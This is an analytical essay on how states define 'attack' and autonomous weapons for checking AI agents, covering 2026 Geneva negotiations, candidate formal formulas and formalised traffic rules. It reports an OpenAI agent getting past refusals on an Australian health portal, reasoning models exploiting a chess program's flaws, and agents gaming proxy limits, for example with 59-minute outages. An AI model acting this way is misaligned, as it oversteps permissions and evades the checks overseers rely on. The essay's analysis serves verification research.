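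By the end of 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had a provisional definition of these systems, which it calls a "characterization". Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a human operator set the target's parameters, or if its user employs it only to destroy objects.

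*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, recounts that the chair had earlier cut the functions in the definition to "select and engage", and some delegations wanted "identify" back. They turned out to mean different things by it. Some meant that a weapon recognises something on the battlefield that matches a profile, and others meant that it draws up the profile itself. On the second reading, a drone that hunts tanks using a profile supplied by its makers would fall outside the definition. The ICRC warned that this would exclude many autonomous weapons. The states might have adopted the word and discovered the difference only when they disagreed over a particular weapon.

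States had been arguing about the word "lethal" for a decade. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States were among those that wanted to keep it because it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others objected that the law of armed conflict doesn't classify weapons by lethality, and that a weapon can maim people or destroy houses without killing anyone. The compromise kept "lethal" but added the clause about non-lethal use, which removes most of the word's effect.

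The argument resumed in the group's last week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Some delegations now wanted the definition to cover only systems that engage targets "with lethal force". In the United Nations' automatic transcripts, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel, Japan and Greece support the addition. Belgium objected that it could exclude weapons with no inherent lethal or kinetic capability, "such as, for example, cyber weapons". This resembles the Tallinn lawyers' dispute about loss of function, although the delegations were discussing the weapon rather than the attack. Several states offered to accept "with force" instead.

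Israel wanted the wording to describe components that operate together "to identify, select and engage" a target, while Norway, Canada and others wanted components that "can" do so. Israel's wording points towards the system's purpose, and the alternative towards its capability. This would matter for verification because a rival's inspectors could in principle test what a weapon can do, but would have to rely on its owner's account of its purpose.

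The hardest sentence excluded a system from the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the "specific target or specific group of targets". Norway understood this to cover a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, but not three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield. Bangladesh wanted to change the wording to "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to choose every target in the group. According to the United Nations transcript of the first day, Ireland thought the sentence created a loophole, because a human's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

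To close the loophole, the chair had suggested that the humans must also determine "the moment of engagement". This ran into practical objections from several directions:

- Israel said that the critical judgement is the choice of target, and that adding a condition about timing would narrow the exclusion.
- China pointed out that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War. Their operators can't know in advance when the weapons will go off, so the new words would turn many non-autonomous weapons into autonomous ones.
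- Singapore observed that nobody can "determine" the circumstances of an attack, such as the weather or the enemy's movements, and proposed that planners take the anticipated circumstances into account.
- Belgium worried that any of these additions would help take weapons out of the definition once a human had chosen the target and the timing.

On the last afternoon the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read an agreed understanding into the record. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on design purpose or primary function. A "specific group of targets" means a group that humans picked out, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and the weapon chooses among its members, the exclusion doesn't apply. No delegation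 challenged this reading when he invited comments.

Türkiye put on record that the text created no new obligations, that the word "must" reflected only duties a state already had, and that its agreement did not amount to accepting the wording as customary law. One reason it gave was that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Article 49 of that protocol defines "attack", a term the text on autonomous weapons uses repeatedly without defining. The definition the group agreed on therefore relies partly on another definition, from a treaty that some of its members have never joined.

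The choice of verb caused similar trouble. A draft paragraph said that states "shall" refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. In den Bosch removed it the day before the deadline. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair called it "monumental" when he presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report and said it still saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots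 Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty and said Russia and the United States were among the states that had weakened the text.

The agreement on wording did not lead to binding rules at the Review Conference in November. *ΟΗΕ* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Negotiators spent hours of the final night arguing over a few words. They gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that only a month earlier, 163 states had backed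 a resolution calling for negotiations.

This is evidence that rivals can agree on a contested definition. The United States, Russia, China and Israel accepted one that covers weapons they are developing, after detailed arguments that exposed misunderstandings. But the definition imposes no obligations. Its text leaves it open to later modification, and several delegations had reassured the others that weapons covered by the definition would not necessarily be banned. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had warned that the definition was the foundation of every later provision and that states must not narrow it. The states that oppose new rules presumably also understood how much later provisions would depend on it.

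It is therefore hard to separate disagreement about words from disagreement about rules. Varella suspects that some of the states defending "lethal" wanted to prolong the talks or leave most weapons unregulated. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, analysed the negotiations with a new dataset and found that several great powers consistently oppose new regulation while weaker states form coalitions against them. Together, these patterns hinder the compromise that consensus rules normally encourage. Ireland concluded that seeking a watertight definition before negotiations was "futile". This may be right for a treaty, where diplomats can leave hard cases to later interpretation, but a verifier has to return an answer for those cases too.

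### Why states may want the word to stay vague

One reason states may prefer a vague definition is that it leaves them freer to act. A definition binds the state that proposes it as well as its rivals. If A declares that disabling a server is an attack, it must apply the rules on attacks to its own cyber operations in wartime, some of which may become unlawful. A government also can't foresee what its forces will need to do in ten years, or what the technology will allow. Several of the states least willing to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons make such weapons.

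Deterrence is another reason to keep the threshold vague. Suppose B will retaliate with force if A disables some number of its hospitals, and A wants to disable as many as it safely can. If B announces that its threshold is six, A can disable five without retaliation. If A knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, disabling five carries a 50% chance of retaliation, so A would disable none if it were cautious. NATO's case-by-case policy works this way, since an adversary can't plan an operation to fall just below a threshold that the allies haven't specified.

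Vagueness also makes agreement possible. States agreed on Resolution 3314 because it left the hard cases to the Security Council, and the Geneva group finished partly by deleting a paragraph that it could not find wording for. A vague rule that everyone accepts can still shape behaviour, since states have to justify themselves in its terms. It also gives them less reason than a precise rule to look for acts just outside it.

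The same example also supports precision. If A doesn't know B's threshold, it might disable one hospital, believing this almost certainly safe, when the odds in the example give a 10% chance of starting a war that neither side wanted. Vagueness deters a cautious opponent, but it is dangerous with one that is reckless or mistaken. It also lets B's government treat a minor outage as an armed attack when a crisis makes force attractive. In Geneva, Austria called for legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which it thought could undermine international law. The ICRC is concerned that civilians lose protection whenever a belligerent can choose the reading under which the rules don't apply. Weaker states have a further reason to want precision, because a powerful state can more easily impose its own reading of a vague term.

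Neither side has much direct evidence, since states don't reveal operations they called off for fear of crossing an unclear line. The deterrence argument is strongest for large attacks, where the victim can credibly threaten force. It is much weaker for A's takedowns of single servers, because A has little reason to believe B would go to war over a booking system.

Automated systems make it harder for a state to leave its definition of an attack vague. A general who faces an unclear rule can call a lawyer, and a government can decide after the event what it will call an attack. But an agent that carries out 200 takedowns a year needs a rule in advance, whether its engineers write it or the agent learns it in training. If the state keeps that rule secret, a rival can't check the system against it.

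The two states might avoid part of the conflict by keeping the agent's limits separate from the legal terms. B could still refuse to say what it would treat as an armed attack, while A accepts a limit on its agent that is far stricter than any plausible answer would require. B would then learn little from A's restraint about when A would go to war, and B's silence would keep its deterrent value. However, A would lose some freedom of action by accepting a limit that international law does not require.

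## Writing "attack" as a formal condition

Whatever A and B decide about the legal terms, the verifier needs a formula that is either true or false of each action the agent might take. A and B could base it on physical damage, loss of service, unauthorised access, harm, or a list of things the agent must leave alone. These formulas would classify the same acts differently.

Below, `a` is an action by A's agent and `Pr[X | a]` is the probability of `X` after that action. If the model returns a credal set, `Pr` is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to `X`. `ε` is the probability the two states are willing to tolerate.

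### Five candidate formulas

Under a physical-effect definition, an action is an attack if it is too likely to cause damage in B within a time limit `T`:

`Pr[ D_B(T) > δ | a ] > ε`

`D_B(T)` adds up the deaths, injuries and destroyed equipment in B up to time `T`, and `δ` is an amount too small to matter. Israel, Denmark and Peru read the law roughly this way, according to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a collection of national positions from the Estonian centre behind the Tallinn Manual. The formula replaces the lawyers' phrase "reasonably expected" with the number `ε`, and governments have given little guidance on its value. Israel speaks of "some likelihood" and adequate causal proximity. Several states, including Norway and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect harm, so the model would have to trace the effects of a power cut from the substation to patients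 in intensive care.

This formula can classify everything the agent does as an attack, even doing nothing. That happens if, for example, a heatwave gives B's grid a 5% chance of a deadly failure this month and `ε` is 1%. Designers can avoid this by comparing each action with inaction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in its design for an AI that predicts without pursuing goals. The system withholds an output if releasing it would multiply the predicted odds of harm by more than a fixed factor, compared with abstaining. With a factor of ten, an output could raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, or a 50% risk to about 91%. The check therefore protects B least when B is already in danger.

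Under a loss-of-function definition, an action is an attack if it is too likely to stop some system `x` in B from doing its job:

`Pr[ L_x > τ | a ] > ε   for some x in B`

`L_x` is the longest unbroken period before `T` in which `x` delivers less than half of its normal service, and `τ` is the longest interruption the states are willing to overlook. For temporary outages, France would add its condition that the victim must act to restore the system. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, count 32 states that had published interpretations of how the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations by the end of 2025. They divide interpretations of "attack" into restrictive ones, which require physical harm, and expansive ones, which include loss of function. They expect governments to converge slowly and never completely.

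An access definition ignores consequences:

`opens(a, x) ∧ ¬permits(x, a)   for some x in B`

The action is an attack if it opens, changes or runs something on a system in B without the system's permission. A gatekeeper could check this against a list of permissions, without a model of hospitals or power grids. But this definition covers far more than the law does. Germany and Costa Rica say that breaking into a network and copying data is not an attack.

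A causal-harm definition puts into symbols the two conditions from the clinic example, that the outcome is worse than the default and that some alternative would have led to a better one:

`u(o) < d,   and for some a′ and o′:   a rather than a′ causes o rather than o′,   and u(o) < u(o′)`

`o` is the actual outcome, `u` is B's utility and `d` is the default utility, or baseline. The agent has to act before anyone knows the outcome, so the verifier would bound the probability that this condition holds.

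Finally, the states could write two lists:

`target(a) ∈ L ∧ kind(a) ∈ F`

`L` contains protected objects and `F` contains forbidden kinds of action. Pakistan's published position comes closest to specifying both. It lists health, transport, energy, banking, civilian supply chains, undersea cables, satellites and telecommunications, and would outlaw using digital weapons to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of such infrastructure.

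The physical-effect and loss-of-function formulas are statements in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "this happens within 30 days with probability at most 1%". Causal harm is a counterfactual query, because it compares what happened with a course of events that did not. Dalrymple and colleagues allow both in a safety specification.

### The baseline problem

Dalrymple and colleagues took their causal definition of harm from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Halpern co-wrote both papers. Philosophers had found counterexamples to every earlier definition, and one had suggested dropping the concept. Beckers and colleagues attributed the problem partly to imprecise talk about causes, which formal causal models could fix, and partly to the lack of a default.

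Suppose A's state-owned cloud service hosts the records of B's hospitals, and A's agent withdraws the service. The hospitals move to slower systems of their own, and B's utility falls from 1.0 to 0.7. As with the clinic, the verdict depends on `d`. B says the baseline is 1.0, because its hospitals have relied on the service for years, so A has harmed B. A says the baseline is 0.6, B's utility before A offered the service, so A has not harmed B.

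Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength of their definition. In one of their examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him, because Robin had no reason to expect them. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default changes and Batman has harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in European countries where waiters don't expect one. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default, and they don't expect a single correct model to exist.

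The examples suggest that A and B could bring evidence of how long the service ran, what A promised, and what other states do when they end such services. But custom settles questions about tipping because nearly everyone in a country shares it. Rival states share fewer customs, and each would pick the precedents that suit it.

Measuring harm numerically narrows the dispute a little. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers et al., 2022) measures it by subtracting the actual utility from either the default or the utility of the alternative, whichever is lower. The withdrawal then does 0.3 of harm on B's baseline and none on A's. If the states compromise on a default `d` of 0.8, it does 0.1. They could bargain over `d` as they would over a tariff, but they would also have to decide how much harm amounts to an attack.

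AI researchers face the same problem when they try to stop agents from causing side effects. They usually penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, so they need a reference point for "unchanged". According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), this is often a scenario in which the agent does nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three reference points: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted, and the state if the agent does nothing at this one step. These give conflicting verdicts on the hosting service, and the verdict from the third depends on how the service contract works.

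| Baseline | B's utility at the baseline | Is the withdrawal harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state, just before the withdrawal | 1.0 | Yes |
| A's agent had never acted, so never offered the service | 0.6 | No |
| The agent does nothing now, and the service renews itself | 1.0 | Yes |
| The agent does nothing now, and the service lapses unless A renews it | 0.7 | No |

In the last row, withdrawing the service and doing nothing are the same act. A could therefore make a future withdrawal count as harmless under this baseline by writing short contracts.

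Each baseline also has its own faults. With a starting-state baseline, the agent is held responsible for changes it didn't cause, such as storm damage. A baseline in which the agent never acted lets it cancel out its own good deeds. If the agent repairs a flaw in March that would have brought down B's hospital network, it can bring the network down itself in June and leave B no worse off than if it had never acted. The one-step baseline avoids this by comparing the agent's action in June with doing nothing in June. But if each comparison covers only the next step, the agent can plant code that runs later, when doing nothing will no longer prevent the damage.

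Another option is to compare the agent's behavior with what a human would have done in its place. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which the reference is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. This makes sense for a company that trusts its own staff, but between rivals, B would be accepting the conduct of A's officers as its standard of harmlessness.

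A low baseline also lets A hurt B without this counting as harm. If `d` is 0.6, A can push B from 1.0 down to 0.61 and, under the definition, do no harm. Jonathan Richens and colleagues point to this cut-off in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), and prefer to compare an action with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues reply that nobody who takes the default action could then do harm. They argue that a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction has harmed the patient, even though prescribing it was the default. If A and B made A's standard procedure the default action, no routine operation by A's agent would count as harming B.

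The choice of options in the model matters as much as the baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car that finds a stationary car ahead and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer's model contains two options, swerving or not intervening, and not intervening would have injured Bob worse. In this model the swerve harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because strict harm requires that the alternative was no worse than what happened. Bob's model adds a third option, alerting him in time to steer around the obstacle, and in that model the swerve did strictly harm him. Similarly, A's agent might have had the option of asking B's police to seize a hijacked server, but A could leave that option out of its model because B's police never answer. A and B would then disagree over the model's vocabulary, here the options it includes. Beckers and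 colleagues say that their analysis identifies such conflicts but does not resolve them.

The causal part of the definition gives B some protection that a simpler test would not. Suppose criminals are about to shut down a substation in B, and A's agent shuts it down an hour earlier. A test that compares what happens to B with and without the agent finds no harm, because B would have lost power anyway. Beckers and colleagues allow the modeller to hold some facts fixed as they actually were, such as the fact that the criminals did not shut the substation down. With that fixed, B would have kept its power without the agent, so the agent caused the outage.

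Two technical problems remain. One is that comparing counterfactual harm in pairs can produce a cycle, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show with three tuberculosis treatments in *Counterfactual Harm*. A simple measure of harm used in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of individuals who would have done better under a different action, shows how this can happen. Suppose B's networks could be in any of three equally likely conditions, and there are three takedown methods. From best to worst for B's clinics, the methods rank X, Y, Z in one condition, Y, Z, X in another, and Z, X, Y in the third. X then beats Y in two of the three conditions, as Y does Z and Z does X. An agent ordered to choose the least harmful method can't do so, because each method is more harmful than one of the others. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking by expected utility, which can't produce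 a cycle.

The other problem is that the definition is hard to compute. Deciding whether one event caused another under it is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and deciding harm is at least as hard as deciding causation. Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to matter in practice, because they expect models of harm to have few variables, but a model of B's power, water and hospital networks would have a great many.

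### Seven hard cases

The comparison of the formulas uses a time limit of 30 days, a tolerance of 1%, and a threshold of one hour below half service. The baseline for causal harm is B's situation just before the act. The list is Pakistan's, limited to the sectors it names and to digital means. In the bank case, the attackers flood the website with traffic instead of breaking in. Six of the cases are generic. In the seventh, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in June 2026 got past the blocks on an Australian government statistics portal and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

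| Case | Physical effect | Loss of function | Access | Causal harm | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper (software that erases machines) in a power grid | Yes, if the model follows the power cut into hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-day outage at a bank | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dormant code in a water system | No, unless the model allows for A triggering it | No | Yes | No | No, since water isn't named |
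| Takedown of a botnet server in B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server also did useful work | Only if it served a named sector |
| Satellite jamming | No, unless ships or aircraft depend on the signal | Yes | No | Yes | Only if jamming counts as digital |
| Naval blockade | Not while B's stocks last | Yes, for the ports | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI agent on the Australian portal | No | No | Yes | No, unless utility includes secrecy | Yes, if the portal counts as health infrastructure |

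Only the wiper counts as an attack in every column, though whether it does in the physical-effect column depends on how far the model traces the consequences. If A and B had tested their formulas only on cases like the wiper, they might have signed without noticing that they disagreed.

Dormant code would probably worry B most, because it lets A cut off B's water whenever A chooses. Only the access formula covers it outright, but that formula treats it the same as the portal case, which Australia's deputy prime minister called relatively minor. The list formula misses the code because Pakistan's position doesn't name water. The position says its list is "not limited to" the named sectors, which a lawyer could use to include water, but a program can't apply wording that open-ended.

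Whether planting dormant code counts as an attack under the physical-effect definition depends on how the model treats people's choices, because someone in A's government would decide whether to trigger the code. If the guarantee must hold for everything that people might do, the worst case is that A triggers the code tomorrow, so planting it is an attack. The same rule would count many other things as attacks. For example, if a company in A can send automatic updates to computers in B, then in the worst case somebody uses the next update to wipe them.

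The blockade creates the opposite problem. It can ruin an economy, and the General Assembly's definition of aggression lists it, but the access and list formulas don't count it as an attack because A's ships touch nothing digital. The physical-effect formula doesn't count it either while B's warehouses are full. Extending the limit from 30 days to a year would probably make the blockade count, but the model would then also have to predict B's harvest, trade and politics over that year.

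Small differences in wording also change other cells in the table. France's extra condition would change the bank and the jamming to "No" under loss of function, provided the service returns by itself once the traffic or noise stops. France reasons similarly about flooding a propaganda site, which it compares to jamming a radio station. Costa Rica counts temporary and reversible loss of function as damage, so it would keep both as "Yes".

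### Permission, intent and attribution

Two courses of events can match in every physical variable while B calls only one of them an attack. A hospital in B may hire a security firm in A to break into its systems and report the weak points. A criminal may break in by the same route, run the same commands and leave the machines in the same state. The only difference is that the hospital gave the firm permission.

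Engineers can add permission to the model as a variable, as the access formula does with `permits(x, a)`. They then have to say who sets its value, such as the hospital's owner, the ministry that funds it or a court. State B might object to a test that the owner had approved, or withdraw approval without telling A. It is also unclear how to set the value for public websites, where nobody signs a permission for each visit. In the Australian case, the government concluded that the agent's dealings with three other official sites were normal because it had looked only at public information. On the portal, the agent had met refusals and got round them. A model could therefore treat a refusal as withdrawing permission. This would work as long as the refusal reaches the agent in a form it can recognise.

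Intent is harder to put into a model, though the law of armed conflict depends on it less than one might think. CCDCOE notes that few have accepted the argument that an attack requires a purpose or motive to cause harm. Costa Rica's definition covers operations "designed" to cause damage as well as those that can be expected to, so a design that was bound to fail might still count. Outside the law, governments care a lot about intent when they decide how to respond. OpenAI said of its agent that the models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That describes the company's intention, so the world model would need a separate variable for the agent's aim, which nobody can observe directly.

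Observers may be able to infer part of it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an AI's behaviour limits how much harm it can believe its decisions cause, so researchers can estimate this belief from data. Harm is measured as the expected gain in utility if the AI had made a default decision instead, so the measure again depends on a baseline. A and B would also need to observe the system in experiments that track the relevant utility. An agent may foresee an outage without aiming to cause it, so the measure could establish recklessness more easily than hostility.

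Attribution matters less before an action than after it, because a certificate concerns one named agent and the gatekeeper knows whose action it is checking. But the formulas can give different results when the agent works through others. If it pays a criminal group to disable B's bank, the agent itself accesses no system in B, so this is not an attack under the access formula. It can be one under the loss-of-function and causal formulas, provided the model includes what criminals do for money. The Czech Republic adds a legal requirement that the operation be attributable to a state or another party to the conflict. A server's condition cannot show whether an operation meets this requirement, which would also exclude a private company's agent acting on nobody's orders.

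Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a predicate can bring all three into the specification by referring to a hypothetical judgement, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. A and B could agree that an attack is whatever a named panel of jurists would call one. The verifier would then need a model of the panel, most likely a neural network trained on its past opinions, and B would have to trust that A's agent couldn't find arguments or situations that the network misjudges.

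### Planners and proxies

Each of the five formulas is a proxy for what B fears, and a proxy can work well until someone looks for its gaps. The one-hour threshold in the loss-of-function formula is sensible for accidents, because short accidental outages are mostly isolated and customers barely notice them. But a planner trying to disable B's bank without crossing the threshold can repeatedly take it down for 59 minutes and let it run for one. The bank is then out of service 98% of the time, though no single outage lasts an hour.

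The states could add a limit on total downtime per month. The planner could then cut the bank's service to 51% of normal, or spread short outages over every bank in the country. Each new limit closes one gap, but the planner still searches all the plans that the limits allow.

Errors in the condition matter more when more plans are searched. Suppose one plan in 10,000 passes the check although B would call it an attack. Officers who draft 20 plans a year would write such a plan about once in 500 years. An agent that generates a million candidates will find about 100. If disguised attacks achieve the mission better than harmless plans, the agent will pick one every time. The condition is equally accurate in both cases, but its average accuracy over ordinary plans doesn't predict what the agent will do.

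Machine-learning researchers have studied this mostly in training, where developers reward a model according to an imperfect measure, or proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that high scores reflect real quality early in training but stop doing so as the model moves into unfamiliar territory. It follows a paper led by Joar Skalse in defining reward hacking as the case where optimising the proxy makes the true objective worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that if a proxy omits something that matters, an optimiser will accept unlimited losses in the missing part for tiny gains in the measured part. In its example, researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to beat a chess engine, and the models often exploited flaws in the chess program once they inferred that they couldn't win by legal moves. The paper also argues that nobody can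 tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do damage.

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that, unlike with a reward, it gains nothing by pushing further. But A's agent still has a mission, and the condition against attacking limits how it can pursue that mission. Gaps in the condition therefore matter most when hurting B would help the mission. An agent that balances A's electricity grid gains nothing from an outage at B's bank, so a crude formula might work for years. An agent that defends A's networks against hackers in B often gains from disabling things there, and a military agent nearly always does.

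AI can also help to find the gaps before A's agent does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers. A and B could run this search together before signing, and it would probably find the 59-minute outage within minutes. But each state could also run the search alone and not disclose a gap that favours it. B would have to search at least as hard as A's agent later will, and B can't know how hard that is.

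### Would an over-broad condition be enough?

One reply is that A and B only need a condition that covers every attack, even if it also covers many harmless acts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" predicates of this kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The states could join the five formulas with "or" and forbid an action if any one is true. All seven cases in the table would then be violations, provided the baselines and lists are generous enough.

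With a broad rule like this, the states no longer have to agree on what an attack is, and a planner has fewer gaps to exploit. Some systems could also follow it with little or no loss of performance. For example, a grid controller that sends commands only to A's own substations can obey "open nothing in B" without doing its job any worse. Dalrymple and colleagues list AI hardware that provably works only within set boundaries among the tasks that don't need complex specifications, and B might accept such a boundary instead of a definition of attack.

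However, the combined condition would stop A's network-defence agent from doing its job, because all of its 200 takedowns a year open or disable something in B without permission. The condition would also cover things that states do openly and regard as their right. Ending a hosting contract counts as harm when measured against B's baseline, and so do many economic sanctions, which Israel points out have never counted as attacks. Pakistan's position also includes digital technologies that spread fear through disinformation, and a cautious verifier might apply that to a truthful news broadcast.

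A sufficiently cautious condition can even leave the agent with no permitted action. In the heatwave, B's grid may fail whatever the agent does. If the hosting service is about to lapse, renewing it may expose B's hospitals to a known security flaw, and letting it lapse means they lose their records. A condition that measures causal harm against a baseline of 1.0 rules out both options. A gatekeeper can't block inaction, so the states would have to decide which violation they preferred. That requires ranking harms, which the broad condition was supposed to let them avoid.

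A condition that looks too broad may also be too narrow. The rule "send nothing to any machine in B" would still allow a blockade, satellite jamming, or the wiping of a data centre in a third country that B's banks depend on. To be sure of covering every attack, the states would have to forbid any influence on B. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on AI systems with no incentive to influence the outside world. That approach may suit a system that only answers questions, but an agent that trades, moves ships or manages a currency constantly influences neighbouring states.

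A broad condition would restrict A less if it triggered a review instead of a ban. When an action falls under any of the five formulas, the gatekeeper holds it and a human officer in A decides whether to allow it. At 200 takedowns a year, that is about four decisions a week, which a small office could handle, though A would lose the speed that made it want an agent. The drawback for B is that the certificate then covers only what the agent does by itself. If A's officers approve every request, the agent can still disable B's servers 200 times a year without breaking the agreement.

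## Treaty rules and industry standards already put into formal terms

States have not agreed on a formula for "attack", but engineers have spent more than a decade turning other vague rules into formulas that a computer can check. Most of these rules come from treaties on road traffic and shipping. The engineers had to choose numbers that the treaties leave out, and some then tested their formulas on recorded traffic.

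They mostly use temporal logic, as do the physical-effect and loss-of-function formulas for "attack". Temporal logic has operators such as `G` ("at every later moment") and `F` ("at some later moment"). Some versions add time limits, so `F[0,3] safe_gap` means that a car has a safe gap at some point in the next three seconds.

### Safe distance in the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries have ratified, requires drivers to leave enough room to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop, but it doesn't define how much room is enough. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff wrote this and four other motorway rules in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument). They aimed to determine from a car's recorded positions,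 speeds and brake lights whether it had obeyed the rules.

Rizaldi and Althoff found some of the treaty's terms easy to formalize, such as "damage" to another road user, which they defined as an overlap between the areas that two vehicles occupy. Other rules were much harder. The convention tells drivers to adapt their speed to visibility, but the speed formula covers only posted limits. The convention also allows braking only for "safety reasons", which they found too abstract, so their braking formula checks only that the brake lights come on.

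The formal version departs from the treaty in one place. The treaty exempts priority vehicles from every rule except the one against causing damage. The formal version exempts them only from the duty to keep to the rightmost lane, because an ambulance that ignored the safe distance could cause the damage the treaty still forbids. This is sensible, but two rival states would want to make that decision themselves.

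The formula for the lane rule also has a mistake. Under the rule as worded, a car must keep to the rightmost free lane unless it is a priority vehicle or is overtaking. The printed formula applies this duty to any car that is not a priority vehicle *or* is not overtaking, which would forbid ordinary cars to overtake. Isabelle can't catch this kind of mistake because it checks only what follows from a formula, so people have to compare the formula with the treaty. Rizaldi and Althoff listed consulting legal experts as future work.

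Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), then worked out how large a safe distance has to be. They compared the points at which the two cars would stop after braking as hard as they can:

- If the car behind would stop before reaching the front car's present position, there is no collision.
- If it would stop at or beyond the point where the front car stops, there is a collision.
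- If it would stop somewhere in between, the cars can still collide while both are moving. This happens when the car behind is faster but has better brakes, and the gap is too small.

Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the resulting checker gives the right answer in every case, and Rizaldi and Immler (2020) later published the proof in an open archive. But the proof depends on the assumptions about braking. Rizaldi and colleagues set the reaction time to zero, because a driverless car can react almost instantly, and took the braking strengths from tyre-friction values used in crash reconstruction, which lawyers have relied on in court. With these numbers, two identical cars travelling at the same speed are at a safe distance however small the gap is.

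The checker was therefore lenient towards human drivers. On 45 minutes of recorded traffic from US Highway 101, it classified 99.74% of 3.9 million readings as showing a safe distance. A version that allowed for measurement error could prove a safe distance for only 90.92% of readings at the largest allowance. The rest were not necessarily unsafe, because that version reaches no conclusion when its data are too imprecise. Two states using such a checker would have to agree in advance how to treat undecided cases.

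### "As soon as possible" and ordinary drivers

The Munich researchers worked with lawyers from the University of Würzburg on a German overtaking rule. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues distinguish codification, which puts the structure of a sentence into logic but leaves words like "overtaking" undefined, from concretisation, which defines those words in terms of positions and speeds. They say concretisation is harder.

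Under the German rule, an overtaking driver must not endanger anyone behind and must return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Courts had held that the overtaking driver may make someone behind slow down if that driver can do so safely, so the researchers defined "endangered" using the safe distance. They took "as soon as possible" to mean that the car must be returning to the right lane exactly when there is enough room.

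They then ran the formula on a simulated manoeuvre by an existing controller for driverless cars. The controller broke the rule because it didn't return to the right lane at the first possible moment. So the researchers weakened the rule to require only that a car have enough room when it returns, and the controller passed. But the weaker rule would let a car stay in the fast lane forever. The paper notes that a logic with time limits could allow some delay, although someone would have to choose how many seconds. The researchers were open about the change and had no stake in the controller, but if state A weakened a rule until its own agent passed, B would probably object.

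Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues ran the most thorough test of formal traffic rules against human driving in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). They based their formulas on German traffic law, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and checked them on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles.

| Formal rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
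|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep within speed limits | 77.92% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Don't impede the flow of traffic | 99.79% |
| All the rules tested | 36.56% |

More than a third of drivers broke the formal rule on distance, and nearly two thirds broke at least one rule. The formula assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is faster than most people can brake, so a realistic human reaction time would have produced more violations. The result can't be compared directly with the 99.74% from Highway 101, because Maierhofer and colleagues counted vehicles instead of readings and required a larger gap.

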